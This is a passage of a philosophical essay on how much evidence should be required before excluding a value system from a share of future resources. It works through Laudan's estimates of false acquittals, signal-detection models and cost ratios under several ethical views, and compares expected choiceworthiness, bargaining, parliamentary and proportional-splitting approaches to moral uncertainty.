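Even the better version compares totals, which is the fault DeKay found in error ratios. The choice of standard should depend on how many crimes a slightly lower one would prevent for each extra innocent person convicted. The total risk from falsely acquitted people could be large even if a lower standard would do little to reduce it.

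Laudan's own estimates suggest that this may be so. Researchers have done very little work on false acquittals, partly because the rule against double jeopardy stops American courts from reopening an acquittal. In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) therefore estimated their number among people arrested for violent crimes in the United States in 2008. About 360,000 were convicted and 232,000 went free, only 15,000 of them after a trial. He took about three quarters of those 15,000 to be guilty, based on two sources. In Scotland, where juries could return "not proven" as well as "not guilty", 71 percent of acquittals for homicide were "not proven". And in a large American study from the 1960s, judges thought only 5 percent of jury trials were clear cases for acquittal.

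The other 217,000 were people whose charges prosecutors or judges had dropped. Laudan estimated that 56 percent of these cases ended for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, and that two thirds of the people in them were guilty, or about 81,000 people. In total, he estimated about 93,000 false acquittals and 11,000 false convictions, a ratio of roughly eight and a half to one. He concluded that the standard of proof needs "drastic re-adjustment".

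Diego Dei Vecchi replies in *Laudan’s Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that Laudan can't blame these errors on the standard. He doubts the sources, because a Scottish juror might have chosen "not proven" for anything short of positive evidence of innocence, and nobody has shown that Scottish verdicts or American opinions from the 1960s apply to American trials in 2008. More importantly, the figures record how confident judges and jurors felt, which is what Laudan objects to in "reasonable doubt". And if that phrase sets no real threshold, as Laudan maintains, he can't say that the threshold is too high.

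The last point shows that Laudan is inconsistent, but someone who thought "reasonable doubt" did set a threshold could still use his figures. The objection about attribution is harder to answer. In the same American study, judges thought the evidence was strong enough to convict in about one acquittal in five. If they were right, those acquittals happened because juries misapplied the standard, not because it was too high.

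About 81,000 of the 93,000 false acquittals that Laudan counts are cases that ended for reasons he describes as unrelated to the evidence, such as a staff shortage or a defendant who had fled. A lower standard of proof would not change the outcome of most of them. Laudan could answer that his total is a minimum and omits guilty people whose charges prosecutors dropped because the evidence was too weak. A lower standard would affect those cases, but he gives no number for them.

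### Mistakes that nobody would discover

We can estimate the quality of the evidence from the two error rates. Taken at face value, Laudan's totals mean that the American system convicted about 79 percent of guilty arrestees and 7 percent of innocent ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 2.3. This estimate is rough because police, prosecutors and juries don't all apply the same criterion. Laudan's totals are disputed, but we have no such totals for value systems, so we can't make even a rough estimate for them this way.

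Nobody knows the base rate of abhorrent value systems. It isn't clear how to count them, since one religion or political movement could be a single system or fifty. The base rate would also depend on which systems came up for judgement. Criminal courts mostly try people who police and prosecutors think are probably guilty. A tribunal that examined every value system would presumably see a much smaller proportion of abhorrent ones. If the rate were 1 percent, a tribunal with a cost ratio of ten and a d′ of 2 would wrongly include about 2,300 systems for each one it wrongly excluded, and would exclude fewer than one in a hundred of the abhorrent systems. If it examined only strong suspects, 90 percent of them abhorrent, it would wrongly include 11 for each one it wrongly excluded. The d′ of 2 is also a guess, because nobody has tested any method of telling the two kinds of system apart.

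Courts sometimes learn of their mistakes, as when DNA tests showed that a number of convicted people were innocent. But Risinger (2004) notes that most false convictions stay hidden because the case has no DNA to test. Statistical methods can estimate how often errors occur even when nobody can identify the individual errors. Kanaya and Taylor (2025), in *Using a Special Regressor to Identify Type I and Type II Error*, apply one such method to miscarriages of justice. Roughly, it needs some factor that makes guilt almost certain at one extreme and almost impossible at the other, without changing how often courts make mistakes. The share of wrong verdicts at each extreme can then be used to estimate the error rates. The method needs a large number of similar cases, and a tribunal for value systems, unlike the courts, would not have them.

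No one can see what an excluded value system would have led to, so a wrongful exclusion looks just like a correct one. A wrongful inclusion is easier to notice, because people may see the system produce horrifying results. (Criminal justice mostly has the opposite pattern, since false convictions occasionally come to light and false acquittals almost never do.) A tribunal that learned only from the mistakes it could see would therefore find reasons to exclude more systems but none to exclude fewer, and its standard of proof could drift downwards for centuries without anyone deciding to lower it.

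For these reasons, nobody could check whether ten abhorrent systems had been included for each acceptable one excluded. A cost ratio sets how probable it must be that a system is abhorrent before people should exclude it. It doesn't guarantee any ratio of errors, and people can apply it without knowing how earlier cases turned out.

They still need the probability, though, and a mistaken base rate will distort it. Suppose a tribunal believes that 10 percent of value systems are abhorrent when the true figure is 1 percent. It will exclude a system once the evidence reaches a likelihood ratio of 90, believing the system is 91 percent likely to be abhorrent. The true probability is 48 percent. In its closest cases, about half the systems the tribunal excludes would be acceptable, even though it is applying a strict standard in good faith.

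### Better evidence

Changing the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. Better evidence moves the two curves apart, so it can reduce both. With a cost ratio of ten and 10,000 cases, half of them guilty, the best criterion gives these results:

| d′ | False acquittals | False convictions | Total cost (a false conviction counts as 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,820 | 13 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 79 | 3,590 |
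| 3 | 1,160 | 58 | 1,740 |
| 4 | 386 | 25 | 636 |

Raising d′ from 2 to 3 cuts false acquittals by more than half and false convictions by about a quarter. A court that stayed at d′ = 2 and lowered its threshold to reach the same 1,160 false acquittals would convict about 510 innocent people, up from 79.

In the first row, the evidence is so poor that a strict standard achieves little. Acquitting everyone would give a total error cost of 5,000, and holding the trials reduces that by only about 1 percent. False convictions rise when d′ goes from 1 to 2 because the court then has enough evidence to convict a fair number of people. The court could have kept false convictions at 13 and still reduced false acquittals to about 3,940, but that would be too cautious at a cost ratio of ten.

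For value systems, the total cost in the last column may matter more than the exact threshold. People who disagree about whether the cost ratio is five or fifty can agree that a better test would help. If waiting does little harm, they can also agree to postpone exclusions while they look for one.

However, the gain from adding witnesses or judges depends on their making mistakes independently. *Too good to be true* (2016) models witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up, where even honest witnesses often fail to recognise the culprit. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased so that everyone picks the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and then falls, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. This happens because fallible witnesses are so unlikely to all agree in large numbers that a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. If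 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the suspect starts out 50 percent likely to be guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent.

*When Consensus Acquits* finds the same effect among judges. If a dominant member or an outside power might control the bench and want a conviction, a unanimous verdict may be weaker evidence of guilt than a divided one. A panel judging value systems would be especially vulnerable to this problem, since all its members could gain from the excluded system's share. A hundred votes from judges with that motive might be little better evidence than one, and a few dissents could make the verdict more believable.

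## What cost ratio do different ethical views imply?

How sure anyone should be before excluding a value system depends on what the possible outcomes are worth, and people with different ethical views disagree enormously about that. A simple model makes the disagreement easier to see. Take a single claimant, and measure everything per unit of resources:

- *a* is the value of what an acceptable system would do with the unit.
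- *h* is the harm an abhorrent system would do with it, so the abhorrent use is worth −*h*.
- *r* is the value of the replacement use.
- *e* is the cost of the exclusion itself, including the wrong to the people who lose their share and the risk that they fight back.

Suppose the claimant is abhorrent with probability p. Including it is then worth (1 − p) × a − p × h on average, while excluding it is worth r − e whether or not it is abhorrent. Setting the two equal gives the earlier threshold for a fixed replacement, now with the cost of exclusion added:

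**exclude if p > (a − r + e) / (a + h)**

A wrongful exclusion yields r − e where the correct decision would have yielded a. A wrongful inclusion yields −h where the correct decision would have yielded r − e. Dividing one loss by the other gives

**cost ratio = (a − r + e) / (r − e + h)**

The size of the share cancels out if all four amounts grow in proportion to it, but *e* may not. Losing all say over the future could be as great an insult whether the lost share was a star or a galaxy, and a war over a star could be nearly as destructive as one over a galaxy. *e* would then be smaller per unit for a larger share. If *e* is fixed, people should need less evidence to deny someone a galaxy than to deny them a star.

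The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these amounts. Each row describes one of many versions of a view.

| View | *a* | *r* | *e* | *h* | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralist total view | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 15% | 0.18 |
| Suffering-focused view | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| Rights-based view | 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 510% (never exclude) | none |
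| Demanding total utilitarian | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −73% (always exclude) | none |

In the last two rows, the evidence makes no difference and there is no meaningful cost ratio, because one of the "errors" is better than the supposedly correct decision.

None of the four looks like Blackstone's ratio of ten, and changing the numbers doesn't easily produce it. If *e* is zero and the replacement use is no worse than leaving the resources idle, the cost ratio can't exceed *a*/*h*. A ratio of ten would then require acceptable systems to do at least ten times as much good with a unit of resources as abhorrent ones do harm, which is hard to believe. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse find it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible world would be much worse than the best one would be good.

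### When somebody else would use the share nearly as well

A pluralist total view adds up all the value in the future and counts many different ways of life as good. An excluded share would probably go to someone whose use of it is nearly as valuable, so *r* is 0.8 when *a* is 1. Wrongful exclusion costs 0.3 per unit and wrongful inclusion costs 1.7, so any chance above 15 percent that a system is abhorrent is enough to exclude it.

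This is surprisingly harsh for people who value variety, because the more kinds of system a pluralist regards as good, the easier each one is to replace. If the share would otherwise be wasted (*r* = 0), the threshold rises to 55 percent, still far below the standard in a criminal court.

Setting *h* at 1 also assumes that a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, and that harms and goods of the same size matter equally. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that someone uncertain about ethics should give bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods such as happiness. The pluralist's threshold falls to 6 percent if *h* is 4, and below 3 percent if *h* is 10. MacAskill also expects people to create bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. If so, fewer systems would be over the threshold, but the threshold would be the same.

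There are reasons to think *r* is lower than 0.8. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the value of different uses of resources to be "fat-tailed", like wealth or scientific citations, with the best uses far more valuable than almost all the others. Part of their evidence is a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If only one value system would find the best use, excluding that system would be a very serious mistake. With *r* at 0.01, the threshold is about 55 percent again. But nobody would know which system it was, so for a typical claimant both *a* and *r* would be low. With each at 0.01, the threshold is about 10 percent, all of it due to *e*.

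Exclusion could also harm the people who remain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues tentatively for spreading power fairly widely, because more people could then benefit from jointly funding things they all want on moral grounds, such as an end to factory farming. The groups that remain might also ban whatever the excluded group did best. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy. Both effects widen the gap between *a* and *r* and so raise the threshold.

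### What a ceiling on value changes

The model adds up value unit by unit, which suits an unbounded view on which twice the resources can do twice as much good. On such a view, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The view also implies that a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed utopia in our solar system alone. People who find that absurd may prefer a view that limits how good a future can be.

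A ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little difference, because humanity's part in the universe is probably so small that value is almost linear over that range. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution matters much more, and its effect depends on how the view combines good and bad.

Suppose that goods and bads have separate scales, each with its own limit, and that a utopia in one solar system gets more than halfway to the upper limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and includes one star's worth of bads. Its goods come very close to their limit, but the bads get more than halfway to theirs, so the future achieves less than half of its possible value. Both one more acceptable claimant and the replacement would add almost nothing to this future, while an abhorrent claimant could still do great harm. Someone who thinks a single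 happy solar system is nearly enough should therefore put *a* and *r* close to 0, as a person who cares only about suffering does, and will get a similarly low threshold.

The result is very different if the view subtracts bads from goods before applying the ceiling. Near the ceiling, an extra unit of good or bad hardly matters, so *a*, *r* and *h* shrink together. If they shrink to a hundredth of the pluralist's values and *e* stays at 0.1, the threshold rises from 15 percent to 510 percent, above any possible probability, so exclusion is never justified. MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views rather implausible. On such a view, if the good and bad across millions of galaxies cancelled out, adding a utopia around one star could turn an outcome no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. Still, two people could agree on exactly how good a future can be and disagree about whom to exclude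 because they subtract bads from goods at different stages.

### Suffering-focused views and the price of conflict

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Lukas Gloor calls value systems "downside-focused" if in practice they mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. People who think creating new happy beings is comparatively unimportant usually hold such a view. In its purest form, a galaxy full of bliss is worth no more than an empty one, so *a* and *r* are both 0. With *h* at 100 and *e* at 0.1, one chance in a thousand is enough to exclude a system, and a wrongful inclusion is about a thousand times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Such a low threshold would guard against the kind of mistake Gloor describes, in which a distorted libertarianism gives every person, "including a few sadists", an astronomical quantity of resources.

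Very few people could pass such a test. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which some respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist we should create it to punish evil people, said that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Those who gave all three answers made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Giving these answers is very different from actually creating a hell, but if even one in a hundred of those people would do it, a randomly chosen respondent from any of the six countries would be over the threshold.

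Nobody could exclude almost everyone peacefully, though, so an *e* of 0.1 looks much too low. Vinding (2020), in *Why altruists should be cooperative*, sees some reason to think that the most worrying risks of astronomical suffering come from what agents do to one another, mostly out of conflict or animosity. Suppose that excluding a claimant has a probability q of starting a conflict as harmful as an abhorrent system. Then *e* is q × *h*, and with *a* and *r* at 0 the threshold is q. If one exclusion in twenty starts such a conflict, exclusion is justified only when the claimant is more than 5 percent likely to be abhorrent. A threshold of 0.1 percent makes sense only for someone who believes that exclusion almost never starts such a conflict.

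Some of the strongest arguments for compromise come from people whose main concern is suffering. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning everything, each can expect 50 points out of 100. But the welfarists might agree to remove only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that both sides would then get about 60 points for certain. Fighting therefore leaves each side about 10 points in 100 worse off, which happens to match an *e* of 0.1, although he made up his figures too.

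Compromise can also reduce *h*. Tomasik has serious reservations about settling space but would accept it, hoping that the settlers would maintain safeguards against suffering in return. In another of his examples, a company that trains robots with a painful algorithm may keep using it only where an ethics committee sees a clear need. If safeguards like these cut *h* from 100 to 1, the suffering-focused threshold would rise from 0.1 to 10 percent. Gloor points out that nearly all value systems could support a narrow fix for one source of suffering, but very few would accept a fix that also prevented all the happiness around it.

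Even so, compromise isn't worthwhile with every value system. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) gives the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors and regard each other as harmful. Each gets 20 sign-ups if both help organise a shared fair, and 15 if both work only on their own stalls. If each club thinks a rival's sign-up does half as much harm as its own does good, cooperating is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to each, and not cooperating is worth 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. But if a rival's sign-up did more harm than one's own did good, a bigger fair would make both clubs worse off. Cooperating with a truly abhorrent value system has the same problem. The essay recommends helping other value systems when this requires little sacrifice and stopping if they don't reciprocate, and Vinding insists that cooperation is no reason to stop defending victims of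 extreme suffering.

### Excluding the harmless

The demanding total utilitarian's result is the most disturbing of the four, because it doesn't depend on harm. This person thinks other people's projects produce only a tenth as much wellbeing as the best use of resources would, and expects excluded shares to go to that best use. Giving a unit of resources to a harmless claimant yields 0.1. Excluding the claimant instead gains 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so on this view exclusion is better even when everybody knows the claimant is harmless.

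Even a tenth may be too high. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss conscious minds running on computers, which might get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They point out that, on a simple utilitarian view, humans ought to hand everything over to such beings and perish once humans are no longer useful.

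Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise over a fight for all resources, for several reasons, including the chance that one's own moral view is wrong. If humans kept 0.01 percent of all resources and digital minds had the rest, a total utilitarian would get 99.99 percent of what is possible. Ordinary humans might still get over 90 percent of what they want, because the future would be so rich.

The humans' case for being included is stronger if excluding them has a fixed cost, such as a risk of war. Leaving *e* aside, excluding them would gain the utilitarian 0.9 per unit. If they held 0.01 percent of the resources, the total gain would be only 0.009 percent of the value of the best future, and a one in 11,000 chance of starting a war that ruined everything would cancel it. If they held half of the resources, that chance would have to be 45 percent. A harmless group that wants little is therefore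 much safer from exclusion than one that wants a lot.

But some harmless people will want as much as they can get. Forethought gives the example of collecting galaxies like stamps, and thinks trade is much less likely to benefit both sides when neither ever has enough. The problem is worse if value grows faster than resources. Tomasik's example is someone who thinks the value of a happy brain is proportional to the square of its size. That person would value a 50 percent chance of getting everything twice as much as a guaranteed half, so they would rather fight than share. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

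The risk of war protects a group from exclusion only if that group could fight. Tomasik accepts that compromises depend on power, or "might makes right", and sees no way around this. A harmless group with no power would have to rely on others believing that excluding it is wrong in itself.

The utilitarian's result also depends on who receives the excluded share. If it went to another rival who would use it just as badly (*a* = *r* = 0.1), the threshold would be 9 percent.

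Suffering-focused views can also count against well-meaning systems. Gloor considers a near-paradise in which 1 percent of lives are constant misery. Someone who mainly cares about creating happiness would rank it close to the best possible future, but someone with a strongly downside-focused view would place it well towards the bad end. If 1 percent of a system's resources produced suffering at the rate of 100 per unit, *a* would be −1. Leaving the resources idle would then be better than admitting the system, even if its holders were kind. If the replacement would cause just as much suffering, the threshold returns to about 0.1 percent.

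### Rights as costs and rights as constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else to "utility monsters", beings who get far more out of resources than others do. On Nozick's own view, people have rights that nobody may violate, even to bring about a better outcome.

The table represents a rights-based view by raising *e* from 0.1 to 10 and keeping the pluralist's other numbers. Including a system that is certainly abhorrent then costs 1 per unit, while excluding it costs 9.2, so no amount of proof justifies exclusion. Lowering *e* to about 1.62 gives a cost ratio of ten and a threshold like a criminal court's, but above 1.8 exclusion is never justified. Even 1.62 is a large cost, since a unit in good hands is worth only 1.

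Counting *e* against every exclusion would lead a believer in rights to refuse to exclude even a system that everybody knows is abhorrent. That would be odd, since courts don't think they wrong a murderer by convicting him. If exclusion wrongs people only when their system is acceptable, the threshold becomes (a − r + e) / (a + h + e), or 85 percent with the same numbers, and the cost ratio is 5.7, a little above Hale's five. This threshold is close to the criminal standard, but using it means assuming that the holders of an abhorrent system have no right to a share even before they have harmed anyone.

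Many rights theorists would reject all of these figures, because they don't think of a right as a large cost. Nozick distinguished between making it a goal to minimise violations of rights and treating rights as "side constraints" on what anyone may do. In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime is rampaging through part of a town, and punishing an innocent person for the crime would prevent worse violations of rights. Someone whose goal is to minimise violations should punish the innocent person, but someone who accepts a side constraint should not, even though the result is worse. MacAskill makes the related point that a moral view can rank every outcome without always recommending the best one.

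If *e* is only a cost, a large enough *h* will outweigh it. With *e* at 10, raising *h* from 1 to 20 lowers the threshold from 510 percent to 49 percent. A side constraint wouldn't weaken gradually like this, although Nozick left open whether it might be violated to prevent a moral catastrophe.

It also matters whether the claimant already has a right to the share. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontological theories, which judge acts by more than their results, often forbid redistributing other people's possessions. But nobody owns the distant galaxies yet, so refusing a claimant a share of them takes away nothing the claimant owns. If that refusal wrongs nobody, *e* falls back towards 0.1 and the threshold towards the pluralist's 15 percent.

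The people whom an abhorrent system would harm also have rights. Suppose that with each unit it received, the system would violate the rights of ten people, each as seriously as exclusion violates the rights of the system's holders. Then *h* is 1 + 10 × 10 = 101, and the threshold drops from 510 percent to 10 percent. A follower of Nozick can reply that this calculation adds up rights violations, which is the mistake he warned against. A constraint against torture doesn't allow people to violate one person's rights today so that others will torture fewer people later.

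The reply works better for a bystander than for whoever hands out the shares. Someone who sells a gun to a man who has announced a murder is helping him commit it. In the same way, people who give a galaxy to a group they expect to use it for torture are helping to violate the victims' rights, and many of those victims might exist only because of the gift. So a rights theorist still has to decide how likely the torture must be before giving away the galaxy is wrong. That depends on how much risk of assisting an atrocity anyone is entitled to take, which no value of *e* can settle.

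## Can the costs be compared when the ethical theories disagree?

On the pluralist total view, a claimant should be excluded if it is more than 15 percent likely to be abhorrent. On the suffering-focused view, the threshold is 0.1 percent. If a claimant is 5 percent likely to be abhorrent, the first view therefore favours inclusion and the second favours exclusion. The views agree above 15 percent and below 0.1 percent, so for someone who finds them equally plausible, moral uncertainty matters only between those figures. However, that person's own threshold could fall almost anywhere in that range.

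### Treating moral doubt like other doubt

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle doubts about morality much as they handle doubts about the weather. Their rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons that theory gives for choosing it. Its expected choiceworthiness is the average across theories, each weighted by your credence in it (how likely you think it is to be true), much as expected utility is an average across possible outcomes.

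This rule is attractive mainly because it allows hedging. In one of the book's cases, Susan is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare matters. One option is extremely wrong if it matters, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain that it isn't the best one.

In the model with *a*, *r*, *e* and *h*, the rule gives

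**threshold = sum of [credence × (a − r + e)] / sum of [credence × (a + h)]**

If the two views have equal credence and the numbers are taken at face value, this is (0.3 + 0.1) / (2 + 100), or about 0.4 percent. The result is very close to the suffering-focused threshold because the harm of 100 is much larger than any other number in the sum.

### The missing exchange rate

That calculation assumes that one unit of value on the pluralist view is worth the same as one unit on the suffering-focused view, and nothing in either view supports this. Utility has no natural unit or zero. Dividing all the suffering-focused numbers by 100 leaves that view's own threshold at 0.1 percent but raises the mixed threshold from 0.4 to 10 percent. Other multipliers could produce any mixed threshold between 0.1 and 15 percent.

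Even very similar theories can lack an obvious exchange rate. Utilitarians value an extra year of good life equally for everyone, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a drug that gives someone nine more years, and a prioritarian who values a life at the square root of its length. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. For a 64-year-old, it is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but only about 0.54 to the prioritarian. If we assume that the drug has the same value on both theories for the 16-year-old, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. If we assume this for the 64-year-old instead, one prioritarian unit equals about 17.

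There are three main ways to choose a rate. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst options as equally large on every theory. For the outcomes here, that means dividing the pluralist numbers by 2 and the suffering-focused numbers by 100. The mixed threshold is then the average of the two separate thresholds, about 7.6 percent.

A second method equalises the variance across theories, which measures how widely each theory's values are spread around their average. If we give equal weight to the three outcomes (including an acceptable system, including an abhorrent one, and excluding the claimant), the threshold is about 7.8 percent.

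The third method is to find content that the theories share. For example, both views might agree about how bad it is when a system uses its resources for abhorrent ends. Or they might agree about the cost of excluding someone. Taking the numbers at face value assumes this second kind of agreement, since *e* is 0.1 on both views.

| What we treat as equal on the two views | Mixed threshold |
|---|---|
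| The cost of exclusion (face value) | 0.4% |
| The range from best to worst | 7.6% |
| The variance | 7.8% |
| The harm of an abhorrent use | 10% |

Our claimant with a 5 percent chance of being abhorrent would lose its share under the first row and keep it under the other three, even though the facts about every value system are the same in all four.

Giving every theory's scale the same range can give one theory far too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs down to 10 billion people living in agony, and has 1 percent credence in a theory that simply forbids lying. Equal ranges make one lie as bad as that agony, so Sophie shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer at the door. The weight each theory gets also depends on which outcomes are possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that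 cosmologists began to realise in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under equal ranges, this news would have cut an unbounded theory's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, even in choices whose effects hadn't changed.

Equal variance is arguably fairer. A theory on which every option is equally good has no influence on a decision, and the further a theory's values are from that flat pattern, the more influence it has. That distance equals the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

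But an equal say isn't always what we want. Someone who starts out thinking that only humans matter and then decides that animals matter too would naturally value humans as much as before and think that more is at stake overall. In one *Moral Uncertainty* example, giving the theories equal ranges instead cuts the value of 100 humans from 100 to 20 once 800 animals also count. Equal variance causes the same kind of problem, so the book recommends it only for theories that can't be compared.

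The pluralist and suffering-focused views may well be comparable. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it plausible that utilitarians and strict negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing bads, agree about how bad the bads are. If suffering is most of what makes an abhorrent use bad, this agreement favours the 10 percent threshold. But they call such comparisons "very thorny" and give an example in which the better option depends on how the theories are compared. Someone evenly divided between three versions of utilitarianism chooses between a cautious option, which almost guarantees a fairly good future, and an ambitious one, which has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future and a 10 percent chance of a terrible one. If the gap between extinction and the best future is set equal across the theories, the cautious option is far better. If the theories are given equal variance, it is slightly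 better. If they are compared by their shared content, the ambitious option is far better.

The comparison also depends on whether we set the scale once for all decisions or separately for each. *Moral Uncertainty* leans towards separate scales, because nobody can survey every conceivable option. But if we first calculate the average value of inclusion and exclusion, and then scale those two results, the gap between them becomes the same size on every theory. Two equally plausible theories would then tie at every probability between 0.1 and 15 percent. The 2025 essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse favours a single scale, partly because separate scales can lead someone to choose B over A, C over B and A over C.

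### Following a single theory

Someone who gives up on finding an exchange rate between the theories could follow the one they think most likely to be true, an approach known as "my favourite theory". An excluder who did this would use a threshold of either 15 percent or 0.1 percent. If their credence in the pluralist view fell from 51 to 49 percent, their threshold would fall by a factor of 150.

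The approach also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in pluralism and 40 percent in the suffering-focused view, then notices that pluralism has two slightly different versions and gives each 30 percent. The suffering-focused view is now the favourite, although this person is no more worried about suffering than before. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the approach, reply that two theories count as one if you are certain that they will recommend the same thing in every situation you face. But then nearly every small variation is a separate theory, and the favourite might have a credence of only 2 percent while the other 98 percent is in theories that reject what it recommends.

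Choosing whichever option is most likely to be right avoids the counting problem. For exclusion, this means using the median threshold, with half of your credence on each side. However, this approach does not account for how much is at stake. It leads to exclusion even when there is a 51 percent chance that exclusion is slightly better and a 49 percent chance that it is a catastrophe.

Gustafsson has since shown, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, a further problem with following the favourite theory. A series of choices that each follow it can turn out worse, according to every theory the person finds at all plausible, than making the opposite choice each time. The same can happen with equal variance and several other methods that don't use real comparisons between theories. This should worry anyone deciding which value systems to exclude, because they might have thousands of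 cases to decide.

### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, develop the idea, which avoids many objections to other approaches but shares a problem with real parliaments: majorities can be inconsistent from one vote to the next. Suppose the options are full inclusion, a limited share and exclusion, and there are three equal groups of delegates:

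- The first group prefers full inclusion, then a limited share, then exclusion.
- The second prefers a limited share, then exclusion, then full inclusion.
- The third dislikes half measures, and prefers exclusion, then full inclusion, then a limited share.

Full inclusion beats a limited share by two groups to one, a limited share beats exclusion, and exclusion beats full inclusion. The outcome for the claimant therefore depends on the order of the votes.

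The delegates could also make deals, but the proposal doesn't specify how. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the proposal precise by replacing the voting with the Nash bargaining solution. We first choose a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the talks fail. For each option, we take the gain over that point according to each theory, raise it to the power of our credence in that theory, and multiply the results. We then choose the option with the highest product. We don't need an exchange rate between the theories, because multiplying all of one theory's values by 100 increases every product by the same factor.

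When there is a single claimant and only two options, the theories disagree, and failed talks would leave each theory with its worse option, the bargaining solution is a lottery weighted by credence. Our evenly divided decision-maker should toss a coin whether the claimant is 1 percent or 14 percent likely to be abhorrent, so, strangely, the evidence makes no difference within the disputed range.

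A third option can remove the need for a coin. Suppose safeguards would prevent 90 percent of the harm that an abhorrent system does but make an acceptable system's use of its share 10 percent less valuable. For the claimant with a 5 percent chance of being abhorrent, the values are:

| | Pluralist view | Suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion | 0.90 | −5 |
| Inclusion with safeguards | 0.85 | −0.5 |
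| Exclusion | 0.70 | −0.1 |

Safeguards fall 75 percent of the way from the worse extreme to the better one on the pluralist view, and 92 percent on the suffering-focused view. They are the best option under both the Nash solution and expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges.

The bargain also depends on how many decisions it covers. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to the homeless or to preventing extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters far more. Bargaining over the decisions separately settles each one by a coin toss, but bargaining over them together allows a trade in which she kills nobody and donates to preventing extinction.

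The same thing happens with exclusion. Suppose many claimants have probabilities of being abhorrent that are spread evenly between 0.1 and 15 percent. If each case is bargained over separately, a coin toss decides it. But in a single bargain over all of them, the Nash solution is to include the half less likely to be abhorrent and exclude the rest. This puts the threshold at about 7.6 percent, the same threshold that equal ranges give. A single bargain is much more sensible than tossing coins, but it requires knowing in advance which cases will come up.

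The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if talks fail, is also unclear, because no real talks take place. Our claimant stays in if inclusion is the default, since any move to exclusion is a loss on the pluralist view, and stays out if exclusion is the default. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness to bargaining, but the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves the choice open.

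### Splitting the share

Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a donor who might give 60 percent of their donations to global health because they have 60 percent credence in a theory that favours it. An excluder who took the same approach, and was evenly divided over whether to exclude a claimant, would give the claimant half of its share.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, are sympathetic to splitting but describe several cases in which it fails. Some choices can't be split, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley. Sometimes splitting is worse than any other option. In one case, 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. Fully blocking either shaft saves the animals in it, and doing nothing saves more than half of each group, but partly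 blocking both kills them all. Splitting the future might have a similar effect, if a half share offended one group enough to start a war and still gave it the resources to win.

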